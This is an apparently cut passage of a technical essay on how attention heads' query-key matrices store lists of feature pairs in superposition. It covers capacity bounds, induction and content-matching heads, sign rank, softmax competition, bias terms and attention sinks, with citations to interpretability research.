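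Half-present blocks again add larger errors. If the query has a feature from Q but the key has none from K, the query-side factor is 1 and the error is √(|K|/d_model), which is 0.14 for blocks of 14 by 14 and 0.35 for blocks of 96 by 96. This error becomes the main limit when one side of a block has many more features than the other. A block with one query feature and 768 key features has an error of about 1 whenever that query feature appears, so neither side can have more than about d_model features. With 64 blocks of this shape, the list can have 49,152 pairs, each with a different key feature.

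A head with 98,304 parameters can hold 589,824 pairs because the list of pairs is highly structured. It consists of 64 blocks of 96 by 96 pairs, and each block is specified by the 192 features that belong to it, so 12,288 memberships describe the whole list.

With ten features active on each side, the noise in the blocks is ten times as large, just as it is in the projected sum. Keeping the noise at 0.14 then limits the blocks to about 120 pairs in total, or roughly two per block. The projected sum could hold only 10 pairs under the same conditions, so the blocks still hold about 12 times as many.

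### From estimates to proofs

Formal proofs exist for the MLP half of the notes. In July 2024, Hänni and colleagues showed that a single ReLU layer can compute the AND of every pair among m sparse binary features with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. Their theorems cover only fully connected networks and are also asymptotic. The query-key argument is still a heuristic calculation that multiplies typical sizes and assumes errors are independent.

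A theorem about factual recall nearly fills this gap. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied a matrix that stores associations between input tokens and output tokens, each represented by a random vector. The matrix scores every input–output pair with the same bilinear form as an attention score. It stores an association if the correct output scores higher than all the others. They proved that a sum of outer products, one per association, can store N associations when d² is larger than N by a factor of some power of log N.

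They also proved a version for matrices of limited rank. It multiplies the same sum by a random matrix of rank r, where Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni use a random projection of rank d_head. This works when r·d exceeds N by a power of log N, so the capacity is again the product of the two widths. For attention, the theorem covers lists in which each query feature has its own key feature and only one feature is active on each side. The correct key has to score highest, but its score doesn't have to be close to 1. The theorem therefore supports the scaling in the easiest case but doesn't settle the case of ten active features.

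Nichani and colleagues add that without the one-to-one condition, when many inputs share an output, the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d. This resembles the restriction on how often a feature may appear in the list. They also show that training can produce these matrices. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss gives the full-rank sum, and one step on one factor, while the other stays at its random starting values, gives the limited-rank version.

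*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) compresses the pairs in another way, which gives worse results. It assigns each item a random label of d_head numbers, each +1 or −1. An item's query should equal its partner's label, and its key should equal its own. Because the item vectors overlap, each query and key also contains traces of every other item's label. The score therefore has an error for every combination of two labels, about m² for m items, while the projected sum has one error per pair. The noise-to-signal ratio is about m/(d_model √d_head), leaving out a logarithmic factor. For 5,000 one-to-one pairs at our widths, this is 0.81, compared with 0.32 for the projected sum.

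Adler uses this analysis to explain why splitting a layer into several heads helps, but he notes that it is not a lower bound for every single-head design. The projected sum does better. He also proves that for arbitrary lists, no choice of weights can improve on the product of the two widths by more than constant factors.

The constants depend on how well the matrix is chosen. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) calculates how many one-to-one associations the best possible matrix can store. With p associations and width d, the limit for a full-rank matrix is p log p / d² = 1/2. For rank d/2 the formula gives about 0.46, and for rank d/4 about 0.31. At a width of 768 and a rank of 192, the limit is about 18,600 associations. This number is only a guide, because the formula is for very large widths and the capacity converges to it slowly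 as width grows. In the paper's experiments, networks of moderate width stored more than the formula predicts.

The limit of 1/2 is proven for full-rank matrices. For lower ranks, Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a matrix can reach their limit, but whether it can exceed that limit is still open. They proved the exact limit only for an easier version of the problem, in which each input has its own set of competing outputs. They found no difference between the two versions in simulations.

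A plain sum of outer products stores far fewer pairs than the best matrix. By the noise estimate above, each score has an error of about √p/d, and the largest of p such errors is about √(2 log p) times as big. In the worst case, the correct output scores too low by this amount and a wrong one scores too high by as much. The two errors must add up to less than 1, so p log p / d² must be less than about 1/8, a quarter of the optimum.

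The sum wastes capacity because it gives every correct output the same average score but with large random variation, so some correct outputs score far above their competitors while others score below them. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the best matrix puts the correct scores just above the highest competing score. Such a matrix would not solve the counting task, which requires the score to stay near 1, but it may be closer to what a head needs to find the right position.

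Trained heads don't necessarily spread their pairs out as the random construction does. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* trained a toy head of width 5 to detect more than five feature pairs. Most of the head's singular directions ended up with a single pair each, and the extra pairs mainly shared the weakest direction. The head couldn't distinguish the features in that direction and sometimes matched a query feature with the key feature of a different pair. Spreading the pairs out might not have helped much at this width, since a half-present pair under the random projection would have an error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The paper calls for more work on heads with more pairs than dimensions.

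## Content matching as a special case

Researchers often describe an attention head as a content matcher, which attends to earlier positions whose content resembles the current position's. Such a head detects pairs made up of a feature and itself, with one pair for every feature. Detecting all these pairs exactly takes one dimension per feature, but this list of pairs is one of the easiest to approximate.

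### Every feature paired with itself

Take 768 orthogonal features in a model of width 768. The terms f_i f_i^T add up to the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the score is simply the dot product of the two residual stream vectors:

W_QK = Σ_i f_i f_i^T = I

score = x_query · x_key

A head of width 64 can't represent the identity, but it can represent the scaled projection R = (d_model / d_head) P from the construction for arbitrary lists. Here R is the whole of W_QK. We build it by giving W_Q and W_K the same 64 orthogonal rows, each of length √12, so the head compares the two vectors after compressing both to 64 dimensions.

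R isn't built around particular features, so it also works when there are far more features than dimensions. Each feature scores about 1 against itself. Two different features should score 0, but after projection and scaling their score f_i · R f_j is typically about 1/√d_head in size, or 0.125 at width 64, as it was for "teapot" and "sofa". Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni put the typical error at 1/√d_model, or 0.036 at our widths, which is the overlap of two feature vectors before the projection.

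This formula doesn't include the number of features, so a matching head has noise of 0.125 even with 76,800 features. For an arbitrary list, the noise was √(|B| / (d_model · d_head)), which rises from 0.125 at 768 pairs to 1.25 at 76,800. The weights for an arbitrary list have to store each feature's partner, but a matching head's weights don't because each feature is its own partner.

The same result comes out of the sum of pairs. If m random features are each paired with themselves, feature j scores

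f_j^T (Σ_i f_i f_i^T) f_j = 1 + Σ_i≠j (f_i · f_j)² ≈ 1 + m/d_model

When a feature is scored against itself, every error in the sum is a square, so the errors are all positive and add to the signal. With 7,680 features, this score is about 11 before any projection. Errors between different features have mixed signs and come to only about 0.45.

With one active feature on each side, about 0.006% of wrong pairs score above 0.5 at width 64, so a query with 1,000 earlier positions would have a false match about 6% of the time. Keeping every wrong pair below 0.5 depends heavily on head width. Among the 50 million pairs of different features that 10,000 features form, about 3,000 would exceed 0.5 at width 64, compared with one or two at width 128.

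With ten active features at each position, the noise rises to √(100/64), or 1.25. A single shared feature adds only about 1 to the score, so it is hard to detect. But if the two positions share all ten features, the score is about 10, give or take 1.7. This kind of matching head can therefore find positions with broadly similar content much more reliably than positions that share only one feature.

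### Partners related by a linear map

Instead of pairing features with themselves, a head can pair them with partners that are related to them by a single linear map. Let M be a matrix that turns each key feature vector g_i into the vector of its query-side partner, f_i = M g_i. The sum of terms is then

Σ_i f_i g_i^T = M Σ_i g_i g_i^T

and the sum on the right is close to a multiple of the identity when there are many random features. W_QK can therefore be a low-rank approximation of M. If M is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, the noise is again 1/√d_head, for any number of pairs.

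Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni illustrate this with famous women and their husbands. If one rotation took every husband's feature to his wife's, a single head could attend from any of the women to earlier mentions of her husband. They add that real models probably don't arrange these particular features so neatly. The head avoids the limit for arbitrary lists only if the relation is linear, so that limit would still apply to an arbitrary set of couples.

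### Induction heads

The best-known matching heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. In a text that has already mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head at a second "Marie" attends to the earlier "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. A head that matched "Marie" with "Marie" would attend to the earlier "Marie", one position before the useful token.

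Elhage and colleagues worked out in their 2021 paper how a model with two attention layers solves this. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there through its OV circuit. The residual stream at "Curie" now also contains W_OV x_Marie, a transformed copy of the preceding token. An induction head in the second layer compares this copy with its query, and the relevant part of the score is

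x_Marie^T W_QK W_OV x_Marie

where W_OV belongs to the first-layer head and W_QK to the induction head. If W_QK undoes the first head's map, so that W_QK W_OV is close to a multiple of the identity, the score is high whenever the token before the key position equals the query token. The induction head's own OV circuit then copies "Curie" to the output.

The second head matches the feature "this token is i" at the query position with "the previous token was i" at the key position, for every i. The first head's OV circuit linearly maps between these two sets of features. W_OV and W_QK each have rank at most d_head, so their product can act like the identity only on a subspace, and W_QK has to read the directions that the first head writes to.

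Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about which word usually follows another are useless, and the heads still found the right positions. Real induction heads can be more complex than the minimal version. According to a correction to the paper, two of the heads in its example model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they can match more than the single previous token.

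### Does memorising pairs produce a general matcher?

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni suggest that training could build a matching head one pair at a time. If attending from feature 16 to earlier occurrences of feature 16 would help on some batch of text, training adds the term for (16, 16) to W_QK. Other batches lead it to add the corresponding terms for other features, and eventually the sum is close to the identity, so the head matches every feature with itself. The same process that memorises individual pairs would then have produced a general matching rule.

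The first version of this argument assumes orthogonal features, and under that assumption the head doesn't learn general content matching. After the head memorises 64 pairs, each matching a feature with itself, W_QK is the identity on a 64-dimensional subspace. A 65th feature is orthogonal to that subspace, so it scores 0 against itself. The head can match combinations of the features it has memorised, but not new features.

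The second version, with features in superposition, does better because random features overlap. A new feature g scores Σ_i (f_i · g)² against itself, or about m/d_model, and a memorised feature scores 1 more. The table shows both scores for a model width of 768, before any projection. Its last column gives the eigenvalues of the matrix Σ_i f_i f_iᵀ after rescaling by d_model/m. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the rescaled matrix stretches or shrinks one of its eigenvectors, and for a perfect matcher all of them would be 1. For m random features they lie roughly between (1 − √(d_model/m))² and (1 + √(d_model/m))².

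| Memorised pairs | Memorised feature with itself | New feature with itself | Eigenvalues after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0, or 4.7 to 17.3 |
| 768 | 2 | 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 7,680 | 11 | 10 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| 76,800 | 101 | 100 | 0.81 to 1.21 |

With 77 pairs, a memorised feature scores eleven times as high as a new one, so the head still works mostly as a list of memorised pairs. With 7,680 pairs, the two scores differ by only 10%. The change happens when the number of pairs exceeds the model width, not the head width.

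The matrix needs more features to become an identity in every direction. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni note that its off-diagonal entries shrink to 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For 7,680 features that is only 0.011, but the nearly 590,000 entries together make the strongest direction almost four times as strong as the weakest. At 76,800 features the ratio is still 1.5. This has little effect on a typical new feature, because its vector is spread over all the directions and their strengths average out.

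The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally strong. If training strengthens frequent pairs more, the result can be very different. Suppose there are 50,000 token features and the i-th most common one has strength 1/i, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off. The strengths add up to about 11.4, so a new feature scores 11.4/768, or 0.015, against itself. The most common token scores 1.015. Despite having 50,000 pairs, this head matches a few dozen common tokens well and the rest very weakly.

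### What training experiments found

The experiment closest to this account is in *Birth of a Transformer*, which trained two-layer models on sequences of characters. Each trigger character was always followed by the same character within one sequence, but by a different one in the next. The induction head responded only to the triggers when they were the same few characters throughout training, but to every repeated character when each sequence had its own random triggers. We would expect both results if the head learns a growing list of (i, i) pairs. However, the vocabulary had only 65 characters and the random triggers presumably covered nearly all of them, so the second head could have learned a complete list rather than a general matching rule.

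A proof in *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) has a similar structure. After training, the score is a number λ_q if the token before the key position is the trigger q, and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on the token at the key position, so the head can attend to tokens that never followed a trigger during training. But each trigger q has its own strength λ_q, so the head is a list of pairs on the trigger side.

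Distinguishing a list from a general matcher requires testing symbols that were absent from training. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) did this in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, using tasks that depend only on whether symbols are equal, such as working out what a short program prints when its variables have unfamiliar names. Transformers learned to handle the new names, but needed surprisingly many training examples for such a simple task. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can generalise to new symbols, with an error that shrinks as the training symbols become more varied.

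That proof doesn't show that W_QK turns into an identity, because it assumes that only the last layer is trained and the attention weights stay at random values. An architectural change by Boix-Adserà and colleagues is more informative. They added a trainable multiple of the identity, aI, to each head's query-key matrix. This one extra number per head cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. If ordinary training built the identity easily from memorised pairs, supplying it directly should have helped much less. Part of the gain may instead come from aI having full rank, which frees the head from its usual rank limit.

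A model can also memorise patterns instead of learning to match them. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences containing a repeated pattern of 10 to 19 tokens, from a vocabulary of 64. With unlimited new patterns, the model learned to copy quite suddenly, after about 2,000 training steps. At the same time, large diagonal entries appeared in W_QK W_OV, the product that has to be close to the identity in an induction head. When the training patterns came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the patterns.

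A pool of several hundred such patterns contains thousands of tokens, so it would have given the model plenty of chances to learn (i, i) pairs for most of the vocabulary. Instead, the model apparently memorised whole sequences, and its attention looked very different from that of the models that learned to copy. Memorising (i, i) pairs may still lead to a general matcher, but only if training favours those pairs over other things the model could memorise.

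In ordinary text, W_QK doesn't seem to start out as a list of (i, i) pairs either. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the weights early in training. Under this formula, a key token gets a high score if its presence helps to predict what comes after the query token across the training text. The resulting table contains associations between different tokens as well as any matches. In a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the cosine similarity between the learned query-key weights and the formula stayed above 0.999 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 at the end.

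Im and colleagues also found strong early agreement with the formula in Pythia-1.4B, an openly released language model with 1.4 billion parameters, except in its first layer. The weights later drifted away from the formula, so matching could develop then. Their small model also gives each token its own dimension, with no rank limit and no superposition, so experiments on it can't show whether overlapping features turn a list of memorised pairs into a matching head. The idea that memorised pairs can merge into a matching head is mathematically sound, but this evidence doesn't show that such heads usually form this way.

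### Testing trained weights for matching

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test for matching. They computed the table of scores that an induction head gives to pairs of tokens through the previous-token head. Each positive eigenvalue of this table corresponds to a combination of tokens that attracts attention to itself. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the eigenvalues for all the induction heads in their model were overwhelmingly positive.

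This is good evidence of matching on average, since the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's score with itself. It doesn't guarantee that every token matches itself, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Take this table for two tokens:

```
[  4   2 ]
[ -3  -1 ]
```

The example table has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token scores −1 against itself. The eigenvalue test fails here because the table isn't symmetric. Any query-key matrix splits into a symmetric part, (W_QK + W_QK^T)/2, and a remainder that contributes nothing when the query and key vectors are equal. If all the eigenvalues of the symmetric part are positive, every nonzero vector scores above 0 against itself, but in the example one of these eigenvalues is negative.

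Counting the negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part isn't enough, though. If a vector x produces the query q and the key k, its score with itself is

q · k = |(q + k)/2|² − |(q − k)/2|²

The first term supplies the positive eigenvalues and the second supplies the negative ones. When the rows of W_Q and W_K are all linearly independent, a head of width 64 has exactly 64 of each, whatever it does, so we have to look at their sizes to tell whether it matches content. In a good matcher, W_Q and W_K are nearly equal, so the negative eigenvalues are small.

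Song and colleagues examined W_QK W_OV directly for induction heads in larger models. In GPT-2 and a range of models with 7 billion or more parameters, they paired the heads that attended most strongly to the previous token with the heads that behaved most like induction heads, and used random pairs of heads for comparison. The products for the selected pairs had large diagonal entries, as the matching account predicts.

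They also found that many of these heads share the same small subspace. It had 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the model width in the other models. When they changed a quarter of all the heads in a model so that W_QK could read only this subspace, copying suffered only slightly. When they removed the subspace instead, accuracy dropped sharply. Exchanging the W_QK matrices of different induction heads also did little harm, but replacing them with matrices from other heads did a lot. One would expect these results if the heads apply roughly the same linear map, but they would not obviously follow if each head had memorised a separate list of pairs.

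### A head that avoids exact matches

Matching can also have the opposite sign. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes a small model with four heads. Two of them attended almost entirely to tokens with the same tag as the query, while another preferred tokens with the opposite tag.

Head 5 in layer 1 (L1H5, counting from zero) of GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of OpenAI's 2019 model, combines both signs. At "red" it attends to earlier colours such as "green" and "blue", and at "cat" it attends to other animals. It does not attend to earlier copies of "red" or "cat", or to variants such as "RED". If the text has no related token, it attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

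Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the first attention layer with average values leaves the behaviour nearly unchanged, so the head must attend less to copies because of their content rather than their position. Its score is highest for pairs of tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and lower for identical tokens, although too few pairs are this similar to measure scores in this range well.

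The symmetric part of W_QK reproduces the pattern without the remainder. With eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors p_i, its score for tokens x and y is

score = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y)

Suppose each token's vector has a part shared with other tokens in its category, such as colours, and a part of its own. A positive eigenvalue for the shared part raises the score between any two colours. A negative eigenvalue for the individual part lowers the score of "red" with "red" but hardly affects "red" with "blue", because their individual parts are nearly orthogonal.

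In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative, but as explained above, this count is weak evidence. An intervention provides better evidence. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero raised the scores of tokens with themselves, and making them positive at half their original size raised these scores further. The groups of related tokens remained intact.

L1H5's list of pairs consists of blocks for the categories, with every (i, i) pair removed. Scoring these pairs exactly would need a very high rank, but L1H5 can approximate the scores by adding a negative matcher to a few category blocks. Suppose ten blocks use 10 of its 64 dimensions and each related pair scores 1. A matcher of strength −2 in the other 54 dimensions would lower a token's score with itself to about −1 and add noise of about 2/√54 ≈ 0.27 to the scores of other pairs.

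### Whether a matching head is a list of pairs

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni concede that their description of a matching head is more complex than the traditional one. They add that if many of the most important heads use linear structure, thinking in terms of memorised pairs may be counterproductive.

For a head that applies one linear map to everything, a single matching rule seems to be a better description than a list of pairs. The rule "attend to the token after an earlier copy of this one" replaces tens of thousands of pairs. It also predicts how the head will treat content it has never matched before, which a list of memorised pairs does not. Work by Song and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They gave language models short reasoning tasks in which arbitrary symbols replaced the names or category labels. Removing 50 induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on these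 tasks but had little effect on the versions with ordinary words, perhaps because the models could answer those from memorised facts.

The simple rule works less well when a head matches some things and not others. The induction head trained on fixed triggers in *Birth of a Transformer* ignores all other repeated characters, and predicting this requires the list of triggers. L1H5 needs two linear maps of opposite sign, and the pair account shows what each adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues found a pair in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "first name" with "title preceding name", that the identity would not capture because the two features are different.

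Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni think it plausible that a head can combine a linear map with a list of unrelated pairs, but they leave this for future work. For such a head, one could fit the linear map first, then list only the pairs whose scores the map gets wrong. The length of this list would show how much of the head's behaviour needs to be described in pairs.

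## What softmax, bias terms and position add to the scores

The counting task covers only the scores, before softmax turns them into attention weights. Whether a head needs an exact count depends on how large its scores are and how many listed pairs tend to be present at once. Bias terms and position information also change the scores, and a list of feature pairs leaves out these effects.

### From scores to weights

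We ignore interference for now and assume a model has 10,000 features, each present at any position with probability 0.001, independently of the others. A given pair is then present at a given query and key position with probability one in a million. For a list of 1,000 pairs, the average score is 0.001. Nearly all scores are 0, a few are 1, and scores of 2 are very rare, so the score is a logical OR over the list. For the earlier list of 64 blocks of 96 by 96 features, the average is 0.59 and roughly one score in eight is 2 or more, so the score counts how many pairs are present.

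How strongly softmax separates the keys depends on the overall size of W_QK. The table shows the attention weights of three keys at two scales. The scale is the number that multiplies each count after division by √d_head.

| Pairs present at the three keys | Scale | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00002 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
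| 2, 1, 0 | 10 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 |

At scale 10, two keys with one pair each share the weight equally, and the OV circuit copies the average of the two positions. If the counts differ, the key with the most pairs gets almost all the weight. A query at "cat" in a solemn paragraph would attend to the "sofa" in the paragraph about statistical mechanics rather than the one in the cookbook. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni weren't sure whether this is desirable. They also mention that averaging is a problem because a feature that the head copies from one of r positions arrives at strength 1/r, while their constructions assume strengths of 0 and 1.

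The scale a head needs grows slowly with the length of the text. If one key contains a pair and 1,000 others don't, that key gets 0.3% of the weight at scale 1, 96% at scale 10 and 99% at scale 11.5. But a larger scale also multiplies interference. If two keys should both score 1 but interference makes the scores 1.1 and 0.9, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at scale 10, and at scale 100 the second key gets almost no weight. A head that averages over tied keys therefore needs more accurate scores than one that only has to pick out the highest-scoring key.

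### Matching tokens on a circle

One commenter on the notes doubted that models often need anything as precise as a count. If softmax mostly picks out a handful of important positions, only the largest scores have to be right, and this can be much cheaper. The commenter's example is a head of width 2 that matches any token to an earlier copy of itself. With n tokens in the vocabulary, W_Q and W_K both send token m to the point m/n of the way round a circle of radius 1. The score between tokens m and m′ is

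cos(2π(m − m′)/n)

which is 1 for a copy and less for every other token. An exact solution would need one dimension per token.

The commenter set floating-point precision aside, but it matters a lot here. With 50,000 tokens, a neighbour on the circle scores only 1 − cos(2π/50,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹ less than a match. To give the match e^10 times the neighbour's weight, the scale would have to be about 1.3 × 10⁹. Even that would fail in 32-bit floating point, where numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both scores would round to the same number.

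Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni replied that their account also makes the most sense when softmax acts like an argmax, which selects the largest score. They argued that in their general setting this changes only the logarithmic factor in the capacity. They think the circle works instead because token identities exclude one another. Each position has exactly one token, but it usually has several features. Suppose the query has two features, at 0° and 90° on the circle. Their sum points towards 45° and has length √2. A key with the 0° feature scores 1, but a key with an unrelated feature at 45° scores 1.41, so the argmax selects it. If the query's two features are at opposite points, they cancel and every key scores 0.

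The circle also has to be in the residual stream already. Mapping 50,000 token vectors to chosen points in a plane imposes 100,000 conditions, but W_Q has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni see no good reason to expect a model to learn such an arrangement by default.

For random token vectors, they suggest projecting to a number of dimensions proportional to log n. A rough estimate with normal distributions gives about 57 dimensions for each of 50,000 tokens to score highest with itself, so a head of width 64 is just wide enough. For a typical token, the closest competitor in the whole vocabulary would score about 0.5 lower. A scale of about 20 would then have the same effect as a scale of a billion on the circle.

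### Sign rank

A list can need a much lower rank when scores only have to fall on the right side of a threshold, and the circle is an extreme case. Sign rank measures this lower rank, using a table with +1 for every listed pair and −1 for every other pair. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) defines sign rank as the smallest rank of a real matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table's. For a head with one active feature on each side, this is the smallest width that lets every listed pair score above 0 and every other pair below 0.

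Take the list that pairs every token with itself. Give token m the query (½ − m², 2m, −1) and token t the key (1, t, t²). Their dot product is

½ − m² + 2mt − t² = ½ − (t − m)²

which is positive only when t = m. The sign rank is therefore at most 3 for a vocabulary of any size. Softmax ignores the part ½ − m², because it is the same for every key in the row, and dropping it leaves a head of width 2, as with the circle. The precision problem comes back in another form, since some keys now have a length of about 2.5 billion.

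Other lists of pairs also need less width if only the sign of each score has to be right. The list that pairs each feature m, out of 100, with every later feature t needs a width of 99 for exact scores. The score t − m − ½ has the right sign for every pair and has rank 2, so a width of 2 is enough to get the signs right.

Search engines that represent queries and documents as vectors face the same problem, because they also rank documents by dot product. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) ask why about 1,000 dimensions are enough for billions of documents. If each query has at most k relevant documents, a result from the 1980s shows that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. The proof generalises the formula above by replacing the quadratic with a polynomial of degree 2k.

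Correct signs are of little use if the scores are barely above or below 0. Bangachev and colleagues therefore study the margin, which is the smallest distance of any score from 0 when all vectors have length 1. For n documents, their analysis of the polynomial construction guarantees a margin of only (2n)^(−2k) (2k)^(−1/4). With 50,000 documents, that is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 1 and 7 × 10⁻²¹ for k = 2. With no limit on dimension, the best margin for k = 1 is about 1/3. They prove that a dimension proportional to k log n is enough to come close to the best margin, so a robust solution needs more dimensions than the sign rank but far fewer than one per document.

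*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed to separate sets of documents. Suppose every set of k documents needs a query that scores those k at least 0.2 above all the rest. With 10,000 documents, this takes at least 33 dimensions for k = 10 and 233 for k = 100. A head of width 64 is too small for k = 100, but that bound assumes a separate query for every possible set. If only some sets need a query, the same argument allows about 10⁶⁶ of them at width 64, far more than any realistic list of feature pairs.

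Training may not find a low-dimensional solution even when one exists. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with two relevant documents per query and a softmax-based loss. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although five are enough in theory. Bangachev and colleagues got close to five with a sigmoid loss, which treats each score separately, and the dimension they needed hardly grew with the number of documents. Attention scores also go through softmax during training, so heads may have similar trouble finding very compact solutions, but neither group trained an attention head.

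### Positions compete

Softmax makes the weight on each position depend on the scores at the others, so heads can compute functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer models without MLP layers as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, showed that this is false as a mathematical claim. His counterexample is a language with four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, where the model must predict the last letter from the first three. The last letter is an XOR of the first two, so neither letter alone helps predict it.

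A sum of skip-trigrams can't solve this. Let g(A) be the total amount by which an A in the text favours T over F, and define g(B), g(C) and g(D) likewise. (Anything Q contributes by itself can go into g(A) and g(B).) The two strings that end in T require g(A) + g(C) and g(B) + g(D) to be positive. The two that end in F require g(A) + g(D) and g(B) + g(C) to be negative. But both pairs of sums add up to g(A) + g(B) + g(C) + g(D), which can't be both positive and negative.

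One attention layer with two heads can solve this task. The first head, attending from Q, gives B a very high score, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q very low scores. Its OV circuit writes "T" when it attends to C, "F" when it attends to D and nothing otherwise. If the string starts with B, the head puts all its attention on B and writes nothing. If the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D and writes the correct answer. The second head handles the other two strings by swapping the roles of A and B, and of T and F.

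The score for Q and C is 0 in both "ACQ" and "BCQ", but the weight on C is nearly 1 in the first string and nearly 0 in the second. In Shlegeris's more realistic example, a head might suggest related nouns in news articles but have no effect in Python code, because there it attends to Python keywords, for which its OV circuit writes nothing. Someone who reads only the head's skip-trigrams about nouns would miss this. Shlegeris concludes that one can't understand a single score without looking at the other scores and at the texts the model processes.

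Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that he understands the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to protein binding. One protein can block another that binds less strongly, but a table of their binding affinities is still correct. He admitted he hadn't realised competition could produce behaviour like this. He still prefers the complete table to a list of what happens on typical texts, because the table can also predict what the model does on unusual ones.

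The disagreement is mostly about what counts as understanding a model. The list of feature pairs gives every score, and the scores in a row determine the attention weights, so the list is complete in principle. But we can't tell from a single entry whether the head will attend to that key, and finding the competing keys that matter takes extra work. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. It breaks down the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Another approach is to explain how far a position's score exceeds the average of the others.

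### Bias terms

Many models add a constant vector b_Q to every query and b_K to every key. Multiplying out the dot product gives

score = x_query^T W_QK x_key + b_Q^T W_K x_key + x_query^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The second term depends only on the key, so it makes the head favour some keys whatever the query is, as if the list contained a pair whose query feature is present at every position. The last two terms are the same for every key in a row of scores, so softmax cancels them. The key bias therefore has no effect unless the head uses rotary position embeddings.

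Kamath and colleagues found such preferences in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their decomposition has a constant part on the query side, which need not come from b_Q. In some of the heads involved in recalling a name, this part interacted with general name features at the key position, so the heads tended to attend to names regardless of the query. Specific feature pairs added to this preference. On a multiple-choice question, they found heads with a constant preference for features that mark a correct answer, which query features for a multiple-choice context strengthened.

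A bias doesn't require a different kind of matrix. If the rows of W_Q are linearly independent, there is a vector c_Q with W_Q c_Q = b_Q, and likewise a c_K for the keys. The score is then

(x_query + c_Q)^T W_QK (x_key + c_K)

*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* uses this to keep one fixed matrix per head. The method works well only if inverting W_Q and W_K doesn't greatly magnify small errors. The condition number, which measures this magnification, was below 1,000 for the heads of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far below.

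### Resting on the first token

If none of the keys contains a listed pair, all the scores are near 0 and softmax spreads the weight evenly over the text, so the head copies an average of all the tokens. Trained heads, including L1H5 in GPT-2 small, usually avoid this by attending to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This token is often a marker with no meaning of its own.

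A query-side bias can make a head attend to the first token unless a pair is present. Suppose the scale is 20, the first token always scores 0.6, a key with one pair scores 1, and 1,000 other keys score 0. When no pair is present, the first token gets 99.4% of the weight. When one is present, its key gets 99.97%. The first token's fixed score turns softmax's relative comparison into a threshold. If the OV circuit writes almost nothing when the head attends to the first token, the head has an effect only when it finds a pair. The circle construction can do the same with a third dimension for the first token, but the threshold must fit into the gap of 8 × 10⁻⁹.

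The resting score also affects how a head treats repeated keys. If the first token scores 0 after scaling and a key token A scores 10, a single A gets almost all the weight and further copies change little, so the head detects whether A occurs. If the first token scores 5 and A scores 0, one A gets about 0.7% of the weight and two get 1.3%. The combined weight on A grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so the head roughly counts them.

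Attention sinks take up a large share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements on a 15-billion-parameter model where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. Some of this attention may not be idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, but also a recent analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input.

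*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink parameter that competes with the real tokens in softmax, giving heads a separate place for resting attention. It absorbed most of this attention in some heads, but others kept using the first token. The final model doesn't include the parameter.

### Rotary position embeddings

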